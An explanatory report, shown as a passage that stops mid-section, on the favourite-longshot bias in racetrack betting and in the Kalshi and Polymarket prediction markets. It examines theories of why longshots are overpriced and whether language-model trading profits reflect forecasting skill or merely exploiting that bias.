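# Favourite-longshot bias and the trading profits of language models in prediction markets

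## What is a binary prediction market, and what would count as forecasting skill in one?

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts about future events, such as who will win an election or whether inflation will pass a certain figure. The usual contract is binary, meaning that it pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Traders read its price as a probability, so a price of 32 cents implies a chance of about 32%. The two major exchanges are Kalshi, which United States regulators licensed in 2020, and Polymarket, which settles its trades on a blockchain. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) put trading on the midterm elections at $2.7 billion across the two, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections.

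Prices on these exchanges are decent forecasts, but betting markets have long shown one regular error. Bets on unlikely outcomes, the longshots, tend to cost more than they are worth, and bets on likely outcomes, the favourites, slightly less, so a dollar spent on longshots returns less, on average, than a dollar spent on favourites. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan found in *Makers and Takers* (2026) that buyers of Kalshi contracts priced under 10 cents lost over 60% of their money.

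Researchers now let large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, trade on these exchanges, and some treat the profit or loss as a measure of how well the models forecast events. The bias complicates this measure, because a model could also make money by always buying the likely side, as long as favourites sell for less than they are worth.

### Contracts, orders and prices

Each contract has a YES side, which pays a dollar if the event happens, and a NO side, which pays a dollar if it does not. Exactly one side pays, so a YES and a NO together are always worth a dollar. Suppose YES trades at 5 cents. A trader who sells YES without owning it collects 5 cents and owes a dollar if the event happens, so the trader loses 95 cents if it happens and gains 5 cents if it does not. Buying NO at 95 cents produces the same loss and gain. The two positions are identical, as Kalshi explains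 to customers in *Buying Yes vs Selling No*.

Polymarket can create new contracts by matching buyers on opposite sides. If one person offers 60 cents for YES and another offers 40 cents for NO, Polymarket converts their combined dollar into one YES token and one NO token. Neither buyer needs to find someone who already owns a contract.

The order book lists the offers waiting for a counterparty, with the price and quantity of each. Kalshi's data feed includes only the offers to buy, because an offer to buy one side is also an offer to sell the other. In the example from Kalshi's *Get Multiple Market Orderbooks*, a bid of 7 cents for YES is also an offer to sell NO at 93 cents. The trader whose offer was waiting in the book is the maker, and the trader who accepts it is the taker.

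Bürgi and colleagues describe the order book for a Kalshi contract on whether US prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April 2025. On 7 May, six days before the United States published the inflation figure, YES was on sale at 32 cents and the best bid for it was 28 cents. That 4-cent gap is the spread, and a trader who bought and immediately sold would lose 4 cents a contract. Depth, the quantity on offer at each price, was small at the best price, with $33.60 worth of contracts at 32 cents and $3,336 worth at 33 cents. An order for 306 contracts, about $100, would have used up the 105 contracts at 32 cents and taken the other 201 at 33 cents. The additional $2.01 is slippage, the extra cost of filling part of an order at worse prices than the best one. A trader could instead have become a maker by posting a bid of 30 cents, saving 2 cents a contract at the risk that nobody would accept.

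Depth can also differ greatly between the two sides of an order book. The sample in Kalshi's *The Orderbook* has 5,010 YES contracts for sale at 74 cents and bids for 75,000 at 71 cents.

Traders often cannot buy at the displayed price. Kalshi displays the price of the last trade, which in the inflation market was 28 cents, although a buyer had to pay 32. Polymarket normally displays the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, so it shows 37% when the bid is 34 cents and the offer is 40.

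Both exchanges group related contracts under a common heading, which Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, call a parent event. Their example is Polymarket's "Presidential Election Winner 2024", which held separate contracts on Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and other candidates. Once one candidate wins, YES on every other candidate pays nothing, so the contracts under one heading are not independent tests of a trader's judgement.

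### What a purchase returns

A buyer can sell a contract before the outcome or hold it to settlement, when the exchange pays out the dollar or nothing. For a buyer who holds, write *q* for the price and *y* for the payoff, which is 1 or 0. The return is then

(*y* − *q*) / *q*.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe apply the formula to a YES contract on Trump bought at 8 cents. Trump won, so the contract earned 92 cents on the 8 paid, a return of 1,150%. If Trump had lost, the return would have been −100%. The formula leaves out fees and assumes the buyer held the contract until settlement, though the buyer may have sold it earlier.

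If a share *w* of the contracts bought at price *q* wins, the average return is *w*/*q* − 1, which is zero when *w* equals *q*. A hundred contracts at 5 cents cost $5, and if three win, they pay $3, a loss of 40%. A hundred contracts at 95 cents cost $95, and if 98 win, they pay $98, a gain of about 3%. The longshots are overpriced by only 2 cents and the favourites underpriced by only 3 cents, and few people could tell a 3% chance from a 5% chance by thinking about the event.

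The percentages differ so much because the two sides staked very different amounts. The sellers of those hundred 5-cent contracts gained the $2 that the buyers lost. But selling at 5 cents is equivalent to buying NO at 95 cents, so the sellers earned their $2 on $95, a return of 2.1%. Longshot buyers can therefore lose a large percentage of their stake while the people on the other side gain only a small percentage of theirs.

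A contract bought at 95 cents gains 5 cents if it wins and loses 95 cents if it doesn't, so one loss cancels nineteen wins. A run of wins is also weak evidence that a trader has an advantage. If 95-cent contracts were fairly priced, someone who bought twenty of them on unrelated events would win all twenty about 36% of the time.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Prices or forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, 60% of contracts priced at 60 cents should win. The standard check is to group forecasts by level and count outcomes, which meteorologists did long before anyone applied the method to markets. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared 85 forecasts of rain with the weather that followed. When the forecast chance was 80% or more, it rained about half the time. Brier advised the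 forecaster to adjust the scale. Anyone with that table could have improved the forecasts without looking at a weather map, by lowering the high probabilities.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a smaller sample from Brier, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not have distinguished the occasions when it rained from those when it didn't.

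The score Brier proposed reflects both qualities. In the form most common today, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), averaged over questions. Lower is better. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it is twice as large. On the modern scale, the ten actual forecasts score about 0.095, and the constant 30% forecast scores 0.21.

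*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gives an example with a market price of 60 cents and a forecast of 80%. If the event happens, the forecaster scores (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 and the price scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster has beaten the market. If the event does not happen, the forecaster scores 0.64 and the price 0.36. One question is weak evidence of skill, but over many questions forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Profit lacks this property, because a trader can also raise it by betting more or by betting on different things.

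Small errors at the ends of the price scale barely change the Brier score, however. If an event's true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is worse than the best possible by (*f* − *p*)². For the 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time, the difference is 0.02², or 0.0004, even though buyers lose 40% of their money on average.

### Two sources of profit

A language-model trader reads a question and recent news about it, then estimates a probability. The gap between that probability and the market price leads to an order. In *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), fixed rules outside the model determine which markets to trade and how much to stake, and can block a trade. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model itself checks prices, searches the web, and buys or sells.

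A language model can profit from event information, meaning knowledge about a particular event that the market price does not already reflect. For example, it may have noticed a poll that other traders overlooked, or read the settlement rules more carefully than they did. It can also profit from knowing that prices at a certain level are wrong on average. It can do this with a price-only rule, which is a trading rule that uses nothing but a contract's price, such as "Buy every contract above 90 cents".

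Nechepurenko and Shuvalov connect this distinction to the Brier score. They show that a forecaster's advantage over the price splits into better calibration and better resolution, where resolution is the ability to separate events that will happen from those that will not. A trader with information about the event should gain mainly in resolution, while a trader who only corrects the usual error in prices gains in calibration, much like the reader of Brier's rain table. Strictly speaking, forecasting skill means having information about the event, though one can argue that correcting a biased price also takes some skill.

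Models may not have much event information to trade on. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) gave four models the same stored search results on questions from Kalshi and Polymarket but hid the market price. All four forecast less accurately than the market. But the study excluded every question priced below 10% or above 90%, so the comparison leaves out the strongest favourites and the longest shots.

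Zhang and colleagues argue that profit tests foresight, because a model can earn it only by being right where the crowd is wrong. They concede that a purchase at 99 cents is almost no evidence of skill, and rely instead on purchases at prices like 20 cents that turn out well. Lasting profit does require mispriced contracts, but when a whole class of contracts is mispriced, a model can profit just by recognising the class. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov similarly object that an agent that bets heavily on near-certain events may show a profit with no real predictive edge. A single win at 20 cents is also weak evidence of skill, since a fairly priced contract at 20 cents wins one time in five.

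A forecast can be profitable even if it is less accurate than the price. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 60%, a price of 50 cents and a forecast of 90%. The forecast is three times as far from the true chance as the price is. But the forecast and the true chance are both above the price, so a trader who buys YES because of the forecast earns 10 cents a contract on average.

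A profit record alone cannot show whether a trader made money from information about the event or from the average error in prices. Suppose a contract on whether a minister will resign by Friday has NO at 95 cents. One trader buys NO because the prime minister has just defended the minister in parliament and the price has not yet moved. Another buys it because 5-cent contracts win only 3% of the time. If the minister stays, each trader earns 5 cents. A language model might buy the same NO after ten searches and a page of reasoning that ends in a 2% chance of resignation, but it might have given 2% for any longshot, whatever the searches found. More trades would help to rule out luck, but they would not show which method each trader used, because all three could be in profit after a thousand purchases.

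## What did racetrack and sports betting show about favourites and longshots?

The first evidence of the favourite-longshot bias came from racetracks, which still provide some of the largest samples. In *Anomalies* (1988), Thaler and Ziemba explained that economists like such data because a bet's value becomes certain at a definite time, whereas a share's value today depends partly on what someone will pay for it tomorrow.

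Racing odds can be converted into contract prices. At odds of 9/1, a winning $1 bet returns $10, including the stake, so a claim to $1 costs 10 cents. Odds of 1/1, or evens, correspond to a price of 50 cents, and odds of 100/1 to about 1 cent.

### How pools, bookmakers and exchanges set odds

American tracks use a pool, also called parimutuel betting. The track collects all the bets on which horse will win, deducts a percentage called the take, and divides the rest among the people who backed the winner. If bettors stake *V* in total and *Vᵢ* on horse *i*, and the take is *t*, each dollar on that horse pays

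(1 − *t*)*V* / *Vᵢ*

if it wins, including the stake. In an example from Whelan (2026), in *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, bettors stake $1,000 and the track takes 10%, which leaves $900. If $450 of the bets were on the winner, each of those dollars pays $2. If $600 were on the winner, each pays $1.50.

In a betting pool, the bets determine the odds, so the odds are right only if each horse's share of the money matches its chance of winning. Whelan remarks that this would be a bit of a coincidence. The odds also change until betting closes, so bettors do not know exactly what odds they will get.

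A bookmaker offers fixed odds, which are equivalent to a price for a bet that pays $1. The prices of all the outcomes add up to more than $1, and the excess is the bookmaker's margin. Suppose one team has a 90% chance of winning and the other 10%, and the bookmaker's prices are 92 cents and 13 cents. Someone who bought both bets would pay $1.05 for a guaranteed $1 and lose 4.8%. On average, someone who backs only the favourite loses 2%, and someone who backs only the longshot loses 23%. Hegarty and Whelan (2025), in *Estimating Expected Loss Rates in Betting Markets*, report that bookmakers in many markets take a larger margin on longshots. In those markets, the usual calculation from the sum of the prices understates the average loss across the bets.

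On a betting exchange, customers bet against each other, much as they do on Kalshi and Polymarket, and the exchange charges a commission.

### Returns by odds

The psychologist Richard Griffith published the founding study, *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors*, in 1949. He used 519 races from the spring 1947 meetings at three tracks and, for some odds groups, added 867 races from that August. He tested whether horses won as often as their odds implied. If a winning $1 bet would pay $5, including the stake, after adding back the track's take, which averaged 13%, then 20 of every 100 horses at those odds should win.

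Griffith was impressed that the odds came close to the true chances at every level, but the remaining error was systematic. Horses at short odds won more often than their odds implied, and horses at long odds won less often. The error changed direction at a payout of $6.10 per dollar, or a 16% chance of winning. Griffith repeated the work on the races of August 1934, when bettors had much less money, and found the crossover at 18%.

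Ali, in *Probability and Utility Estimates for Racetrack Bettors* (1977), found the same pattern in 20,247 harness races, in which horses pull a light cart. Ali grouped horses by their rank in the betting (favourites, second favourites and so on) instead of their odds, then compared each group's average odds with how often its horses won. The bias therefore did not depend on how Griffith had sorted the horses.

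*Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) uses the largest of these samples, the official records of all 6.4 million starts by horses in American races from 1992 to 2001. Betting on the favourite in every race would have lost 5.5% of the money staked. The loss was roughly constant at 18% for horses between 4/1 and 9/1, and rose to about 61% for horses at 100/1 or longer.

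Betting at random lost 23%, which is more than the average dollar in the pool lost. This is because a random bettor puts as much on a longshot as on the favourite, while the crowd puts most of its money on horses with a real chance.

The bias is not limited to pool betting. Snowberg and Wolfers found a similar pattern in 380,000 starts in Britain, where bookmakers set the odds, and in 2.7 million in Australia, where bookmakers compete with a state-run pool. *Empirical Evidence on the Preferences of Racetrack Bettors* (Jullien and Salanié, 2005) describes 34,443 British flat races from 1986 to 1995. Backers lost less than 10 pence per pound bet at evens, but 25 pence at 10/1. Whelan adds that the bias is evident in the online bookmaking that has since spread around the world.

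*The Favorite Longshot Midas* (Green, Lee and Rothschild, 2018) reports American data in which a dollar bet at evens returned 85 cents and a dollar bet at 30/1 returned 63 cents. The 15% loss at evens is larger than the 5.5% loss that Snowberg and Wolfers found for favourites, but longshots lost more than favourites in all the samples.

| Odds | Equivalent contract price | Average return | Market |
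|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | 50 cents | −15% | American pools (Green and colleagues) |
| 1/1 | 50 cents | loss under 10% | British bookmakers (Jullien and Salanié) |
| 4/1 to 9/1 | 20 to 10 cents | about −18% | American pools (Snowberg and Wolfers) |
| 10/1 | 9 cents | −25% | British bookmakers (Jullien and Salanié) |
| 30/1 | 3 cents | −37% | American pools (Green and colleagues) |
| 100/1 or longer | 1 cent or less | about −61% | American pools (Snowberg and Wolfers) |

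These studies are much more informative about cheap contracts than about expensive ones. A racing favourite is often a horse at 2/1, or a contract at 33 cents. The odds scale on Snowberg and Wolfers' chart starts at 1/3, or 75 cents. Racing therefore offers little evidence about contracts at 95 cents, except by inference from the longshots on the other side of the bet.

### Hong Kong, baseball and football

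Some markets do not show the bias. Snowberg and Wolfers cite Busche and Hall, who in 1988 found no sign of it in 2,653 Hong Kong races. Busche confirmed the result in 1994 with another 2,690 races in Hong Kong and 1,738 in Japan. Chance could hide a small bias in samples of this size, but Griffith had detected one with 1,386 races, and the Hong Kong result held up in new data. These exceptions seem to reflect a real difference between betting publics, or between the pools they bet in.

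In American baseball the bias seemed to run the other way. Linda and Bill Woodland reported in 1994 that bettors overvalued favourites and undervalued underdogs, though not by enough for anyone to profit after commissions. Other economists corrected the Woodlands' commission estimates and test statistics, and could no longer reject the hypothesis that the prices were efficient. Slight underdogs still looked underbet, however, and whether the underdog was playing at home seemed to matter. Woodland and Woodland (2003), in *The Reverse Favourite-longshot Bias and Market Efficiency in Major League Baseball*, added the 1990 to 1999 seasons, found a reverse bias of almost identical strength, and concluded that it "appears to be permanent".

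Even if the Woodlands are right, baseball has few real longshots. In a recent sample of games in *The Profit—Bias Identity in Sports Betting* (Dmochowski, 2026), the bookmaker's prices implied that a bet on the home side had between a 39% and a 67% chance of winning. A baseball underdog is therefore more like a 40-cent contract than a 5-cent one, and there could be a reverse bias among 40-cent contracts even if the usual bias holds at the extremes.

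Football is a harder exception to dismiss, because the evidence comes from a betting exchange. Angelini, De Angelis and Singleton (2021) studied exchange prices before matches and around the first goal, and found a reverse bias, with favourites overpriced, both before and during play. The mispricing tended to grow when the goal was a surprise, such as one by a longshot team late in the match. A trader therefore cannot assume that Kalshi or Polymarket will repeat the racetrack pattern just because people bet there too.

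### When bettors prefer favourites but the price is right

In a pool, the horses that attract too much money are overpriced by definition. A bookmaker's odds need not follow the money. Dmochowski's study separates the two by asking where a bookmaker's profit comes from. When both sides of a bet pay the same, the expected profit per dollar staked is

(1 − *φ*)/2 + 2(1 + *φ*)(*θλ* + *c*).

Here *φ* is the gain on a winning one-dollar bet, *θ* is the error in the price, and *λ* is how far the public's money leans towards one side. The first term is the hold, which the bookmaker keeps when the bets on the two sides balance. The last term, *c*, is the covariance between the share of money on a side and whether that side loses. It is positive if the public tends to put more on a side in the games that side loses.

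The bookmaker's extra profit depends on the price error multiplied by the lean, so neither adds anything without the other. At the standard American price, *φ* is 0.909 and the hold is 4.5 cents on the dollar. If the public leans 25 percentage points towards favourites and the bookmaker overprices favourites by 3 percentage points, the bookmaker gains another 2.9 cents.

Dmochowski applied a more general version of the formula to 1,139 baseball games at a large North American bookmaker. The share of money on favourites was 24 to 30 percentage points higher than the prices implied, which in a pool would have made favourites very poor value. Yet the prices showed no detectable error, and the bookmaker earned 5.20% of the money staked, statistically indistinguishable from the 4.39% hold built into its odds. The odds also did not move measurably when the public's money shifted.

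The estimate is imprecise, however, because profits varied widely from game to game. The 95% confidence interval for the bookmaker's profit ran from 0.88% to 9.35%, and favourites could have been overpriced by up to 3.7 points without the data showing it. The study is therefore good evidence that a popular side need not be badly overpriced, but it could not have detected an error of 2 points, which is enough to make a 5-cent contract a poor purchase.

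### Did backing favourites make money?

At the racetrack, bets on favourites usually still lost money, but less than bets on longshots. In the 1947 races Griffith studied, no group of horses broke even after the track's take was deducted. Hausch, Ziemba and Rubinstein (1981), in *Efficiency of the Market for Racetrack Betting*, concluded from their own data and earlier studies that favourites were underbet, but not by enough to make bets on the winner profitable. Jullien and Salanié found an expected loss in Britain at all odds except a few short ones, at which very few horses ran. Suhonen (2011) also wrote that people who back favourites in Finnish harness racing lose less than people who back longshots.

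Whelan (2026) explains in *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias* that economists distinguish two standards of market efficiency. A betting market is weakly efficient if no easy strategy makes money, and strongly efficient if every bet has the same expected return. Most racetracks met only the weak standard. A bettor who pays the track's full take may therefore be unable to profit from a bias, even if it is large, stable and well known.

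Part of the reason is that bettors in a pool cannot bet against a horse. Someone who thinks a 100/1 horse is overpriced can only back the others and pay the take on those bets. Selling would not have earned much either. Buyers at 100/1 lost 61% of their stakes, but that is only about 0.6 cents for every 99 cents a seller would risk, and some of it is the track's take.

Thaler and Ziemba suggested that bets on extreme favourites had positive returns, but Snowberg and Wolfers found no such returns in any of their datasets. The original result may have been luck, since few horses start at such short odds. If 100 horses each have a 90% chance of winning, the share that wins will often be 3 percentage points above or below 90%. At fair odds, that would produce a profit or loss of about 3%.

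Snowberg and Wolfers found no statistically significant difference between the last race of the day and other races in how much bettors neglected favourites. Several earlier studies had found that bettors neglected favourites even more in the last race, perhaps because they were trying to win back their losses. That had suggested another betting opportunity, but Snowberg and Wolfers note that those studies had small samples.

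More elaborate betting methods based on prices did better. Hausch, Ziemba and Rubinstein used the odds in the win pool to estimate each horse's chance of finishing in the first two or the first three. Tracks run separate pools for those bets, and the system backed a horse when too little money was bet on it there for its estimated chance. It made substantial profits in tests on past races, using no information about the horses except the betting. Ziemba (2023), in *Pari-mutuel betting markets*, credits mathematical models of this general kind with turning racetrack betting into a financial market in which professional syndicates operate like hedge funds.

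Large bettors also stopped paying the full take. Green and colleagues describe rebates, which return part of the take to people who bet away from the track. These bettors back favourites late, when the odds are nearly final, and may profit. Their bets reduce the bias but do not remove it. On Snowberg and Wolfers' figures, a rebate of 6 cents per dollar staked would have turned a 5.5% loss on favourites into a small gain, if the bettor's own money did not push the odds down.

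## Why would longshots sell for more than they are worth?

Whether a trader can profit from the favourite-longshot bias depends on its cause. If buyers overestimate a longshot's chances, a trader can profit by taking the other side. If the discount on favourites only compensates buyers for locking up their money for a year, the trader earns nothing extra. Economists have proposed both explanations and several others, most of which predict similar prices for simple bets.

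### Love of risk or misjudged chances

The traditional explanation is that bettors know the chances but like risk. A horse at 100/1 offers a small chance of a large prize, and someone who enjoys that prospect will accept a worse average return. The thrill of holding the ticket, or bragging rights from picking an outsider, would have the same effect on prices. But most people avoid risk when larger sums are at stake. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, objects that bettors would seek risk on average only if self-selection into betting were very strong.

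The main alternative is that bettors misjudge small chances. Psychologists have found that people are poor at telling small probabilities from tiny ones, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built this into prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose between gambles. Snowberg and Wolfers found that a standard curve of this kind fits American racing closely. If the true chance is *p*, bettors behave as if it were

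exp(−(−ln *p*)^0.928).

On this curve they treat a 1% chance as 1.6%, a 3% chance as 4.1%, and a 95% chance as 93.8%.

We cannot tell the two explanations apart from the odds on winners alone. Either one can fit any pattern of returns perfectly, given the right assumption about how much bettors enjoy large prizes or how badly they misjudge the chances. Snowberg and Wolfers therefore turned to bets on more than one horse. An exacta pays if the bettor names the first two finishers in order, a quinella if the bettor names them in either order, and a trifecta if the bettor names the first three in order.

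An exacta might name a 4/1 horse to win and a 9/1 horse to come second. At those odds, a claim to $1 if the horse wins costs 20 cents for the first horse and 10 cents for the second. Claims on all the horses except the 4/1 horse total 80 cents, so if that horse wins, the 9/1 horse's implied chance of coming second is 10/80, or 12.5%. A bettor who judges the two stages separately, with the same errors as in ordinary bets, would pay 0.20 × 0.125, or 2.5 cents, which means odds of 39/1. The same calculation for the reverse order gives 44/1. Snowberg and Wolfers report average odds of exactly 39/1 and 44/1 for such pairs. A risk lover, by contrast, would care only about the final prize, and would accept the same poor return from a 39/1 exacta as from a 39/1 horse.

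Across all the races, misjudged chances predicted the odds on these bets better than love of risk did.

| Bet | Number of bets | Average error, love of risk | Average error, misjudged chances | How often misjudged chances came closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

Snowberg and Wolfers got almost the same results when they replaced the calculation for second place with the actual record of second-place finishes. They also compared exacta and quinella odds to infer which of the top two horses was more likely to have won. The inferences based on misjudged chances were positively related to the race outcomes, and those based on love of risk were negatively related.

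However, neither explanation fits very well, especially at long odds. The test also assumes that bettors judge each stage of an exacta separately. Someone who misjudged the chance of the whole exacta in one step would produce the same odds as a risk lover. Snowberg and Wolfers's evidence therefore supports one kind of misjudgement and counts against any theory in which the bias depends only on the overall chance of winning.

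Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe raise two problems with using misjudged chances to explain prices on Polymarket. If people mainly misjudge very small and very large chances, prices should be least accurate at the extremes. But with every contract weighted equally, the largest errors were about 6 percentage points near 35 cents and 7 points near 60 cents, and the error below 10 cents never exceeded about half a point. The favourite-longshot bias was also missing from sports contracts, where it should appear if it comes from a general human error.

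They also doubt that love of risk explains the high prices, because the accounts that habitually bought longshots did about as badly per dollar as everyone else who bought them. This evidence is weaker, because people who buy the same contract at 5 cents get the same return whether they enjoy the gamble or have misread the odds. Risk-lovers could therefore raise the price without doing worse than other buyers.

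### Insiders and late bets

Hyun Song Shin proposed in the early 1990s that bookmakers shorten the odds on longshots to protect themselves from insiders. Suppose a few customers know which horse will win. The bookmaker loses about 10 cents on each dollar they bet on a favourite priced at 91 cents, but about $8 on each dollar they bet on a longshot priced at 11 cents.

Suppose one horse in a two-horse race has a 90% chance of winning and the other has 10%. Insiders place 2% of the money, and ordinary bettors divide the rest according to the true chances. Under Shin's model, a bookmaker who just breaks even would charge about 91 cents and 11 cents for a bet that pays $1. The markup is about a cent on each horse, but ordinary bettors lose on average 1% of their stake on the favourite and 9% on the longshot, even though nobody has misjudged the chances.

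Shin's explanation cannot account for the bias in betting pools, where no bookmaker sets the odds. Makers on an exchange face a similar risk to bookmakers, because better-informed traders may accept their offers. But makers who feared insiders would lower their bids for cheap contracts enough to cover the expected losses, whereas Bürgi and colleagues found that makers on Kalshi lost money on the cheap contracts they bought.

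Private information can also distort a pool if bettors act on it too late for others to respond. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen developed this idea in work published in 2010. Suppose two horses look evenly matched, and ten bettors each have an independent private tip that is right 60% of the time. Each bets a dollar at the last moment, and six choose the first horse. If the track takes no cut, that horse's final price is 60 cents. But six tips against four imply a 69% chance that it wins, so the favourite is too cheap and the other too expensive. Anyone who saw the final bets would want to back the favourite, but by then betting has closed.

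The size and direction of this error depend on how much of the money reflects information rather than noise. The theory is therefore consistent with tracks that show no bias, such as those in Hong Kong, but this flexibility also makes it harder to refute. The theory fits Kalshi and Polymarket less well, because trades there change the visible price and other traders can respond before the event.

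### Disagreement with limited budgets

A market can also overprice longshots when its traders are right on average. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, assumes that traders care only about expected profit and have fixed budgets. Each trader then spends their whole budget on YES if they think the event's probability is above the price, and on NO if they think it is below.

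A dollar buys three YES contracts at 33 cents each, but only one and a half NO contracts at 67 cents each. Every YES needs a matching NO, so the market balances only if traders spend twice as much on NO as on YES. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, two-thirds of the traders must think the chance is below 33%. More generally, at a price *q*, a share *q* of the traders think the chance is above *q*.

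The price reveals little else about what traders believe. The average belief is lowest if the YES buyers think the chance is barely above *q* and everyone else thinks it is zero, which gives *q* × *q*. It is highest if the YES buyers are certain and everyone else puts the chance just below *q*, which gives *q* + (1 − *q*)*q*. The average belief must therefore lie between

*q*² and 2*q* − *q*².

At a price of 50 cents, traders' average belief could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, and at 5 cents it could be anywhere from 0.25% to 9.75%. Manski calls prices near zero and one very informative because the range there is narrow in percentage points. The range is still very wide for a buyer, because if the average belief is correct, the expected return at 5 cents could be anything from −95% to +95%.

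The bounds allow an error in either direction, but a symmetric spread of beliefs produces the favourite-longshot bias. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and traders' beliefs are spread evenly between zero and 20%. In Manski's market the price is 16.7 cents, because one-sixth of the traders think the chance is higher than 16.7%. YES buyers therefore lose 40% on average, even though the average belief is correct. The price stays this high because pessimists pay 83 cents for each NO, which offsets their five-to-one majority.

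Manski shows that the result still holds if traders adjust their beliefs towards the price when they see it, without crossing it. *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2009) lets traders draw correct conclusions from the price about what others know. If traders started with different opinions and have limited budgets, the price still reacts too little to new information. Good news makes YES more expensive, so the optimists' budgets buy fewer contracts, while NO becomes cheaper and the pessimists can buy more. This keeps the price too close to the middle, and the error grows as opinions differ more.

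Manski's result seemed to threaten the use of prices as forecasts, and two replies argued that it depends on an extreme assumption. Gjerstad, and separately Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, gave traders some dislike of risk, so that they stake more when they see a larger advantage instead of always staking everything. In the simplest case, where a trader values money by its logarithm, someone with wealth *W* who believes the chance is *b* buys

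*W*(*b* − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

Each trader's demand for YES contracts is proportional to the gap between the trader's belief and the price, and negative demand means buying NO contracts. Purchases and sales therefore balance when the price equals the average belief. In the example above, the price falls from 16.7 cents to 10 cents.

If traders are more willing to take risks than this, the favourite-longshot bias returns, and if they are less willing, prices become too extreme. Gjerstad's result therefore means that the bias can occur even when traders dislike risk, as long as they dislike it only mildly. Gjerstad found that prices stayed close to average beliefs for typical estimates of risk aversion. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the gap between prices and average beliefs was usually less than a percentage point when beliefs covered a 10-point range, though it was larger near zero and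 one.

These replies are more reassuring to someone who reads prices as forecasts than to someone who buys longshots, because an error of one cent can be a large share of a longshot's price. Disagreement could therefore contribute to the bias even in the markets described by Gjerstad and by Wolfers and Zitzewitz. It is doubtful that real traders stake money in either of these ways. The median trade in the Kalshi data was $35, which Bürgi and colleagues consider too small to reflect a careful division of the trader's wealth.

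### Waiting and fees

Traders can wait much longer to be paid in a prediction market than at a racetrack. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) added this delay to Manski's model. A buyer of a 90-cent favourite gives up the use of 90 cents until settlement, while the buyer on the other side gives up only 10 cents.

Suppose traders want $1.10 at settlement for every dollar they commit today. They will then buy YES at 90 cents only if they think its chance is above 99%, since 0.90 × 1.10 is 0.99. They will buy NO at 10 cents if they think the chance of YES is below 89%. A trader who thinks the chance is 95% buys neither, although YES looks 5 cents too cheap. With most plausible spreads of belief, the delay until settlement removes more potential buyers of the favourite than of the longshot, so the favourite's price falls.

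Page and Clemen tested the prediction on more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets. Prices were reasonably well calibrated close to settlement but showed a clear favourite-longshot bias for events further in the future. Because traders had to wait for their money, only those who needed a fairly low return could profit from the bias.

This explanation works well for an election a year away but not for contracts that settle tomorrow. At an interest rate of 5% a year, tying up 95 cents for ten days costs about an eighth of a cent in lost interest. Bürgi and colleagues looked only at the last ten days of trading and found the bias on every one. Kalshi and Polymarket have also begun offering interest on open positions, which should reduce the effect in distant markets.

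Fees can produce a pattern of losses that looks like the bias even when prices are right. *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* (Whelan, 2023) starts with traders whose beliefs are correct on average and a market that would price every contract accurately without fees. If the exchange charges a flat fee of 1 cent per contract and prices barely change, buyers lose about 1 cent per contract on average. That is 17% of the 6 cents paid in total for a 5-cent contract, but only 1% of the 96 cents paid for a 95-cent contract.

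The fee also keeps out traders whose beliefs are close to the price, because they expect to gain less than the fee. In Whelan's model, these traders have the most accurate beliefs. The price remains roughly right only because the errors of the remaining optimists and pessimists offset each other.

In Whelan's calculations, the flat fee lowered the prices of the cheapest contracts to as much as 15% below their true value, but buyers still lost up to about 25% after paying the fee. Kalshi's fee at the time shrank towards zero for very cheap and very expensive contracts, and under that formula buyers of the cheapest contracts lost only about 3.5%. Fees of this kind therefore cannot explain the losses of more than 60% on Kalshi's cheapest contracts. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found longshot losses in Polymarket markets with no reported fees.

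### Makers, takers and a small common error

Bürgi and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a model of Kalshi to explain why takers do worse than makers, and why both lose on cheap contracts.

The model begins with beliefs. If the true chance of an event is *p*, the average trader believes it is

*p* + β(0.5 − *p*).

The number β measures how far traders' beliefs lean towards 50%. If β is zero, traders are right on average. If β is 0.09, they think on average that a 5% chance is 9% and that a 95% chance is 91%. Individual beliefs follow a bell curve around this average, and the width of the curve measures how much traders disagree.

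Each trader then chooses between accepting an existing offer and posting a new one. In the inflation market described earlier, a trader could buy YES immediately at 32 cents or post a bid at 28. Ignoring the fee, suppose there is a 60% chance that someone will accept a posted bid. A trader who believes YES has a 50% chance expects to gain 18 cents by accepting the offer and 13.2 cents (60% of 22) by posting, so accepts. A trader who believes YES has a 34% chance expects to gain 2 cents by accepting and 3.6 cents (60% of 6) by posting, so posts.

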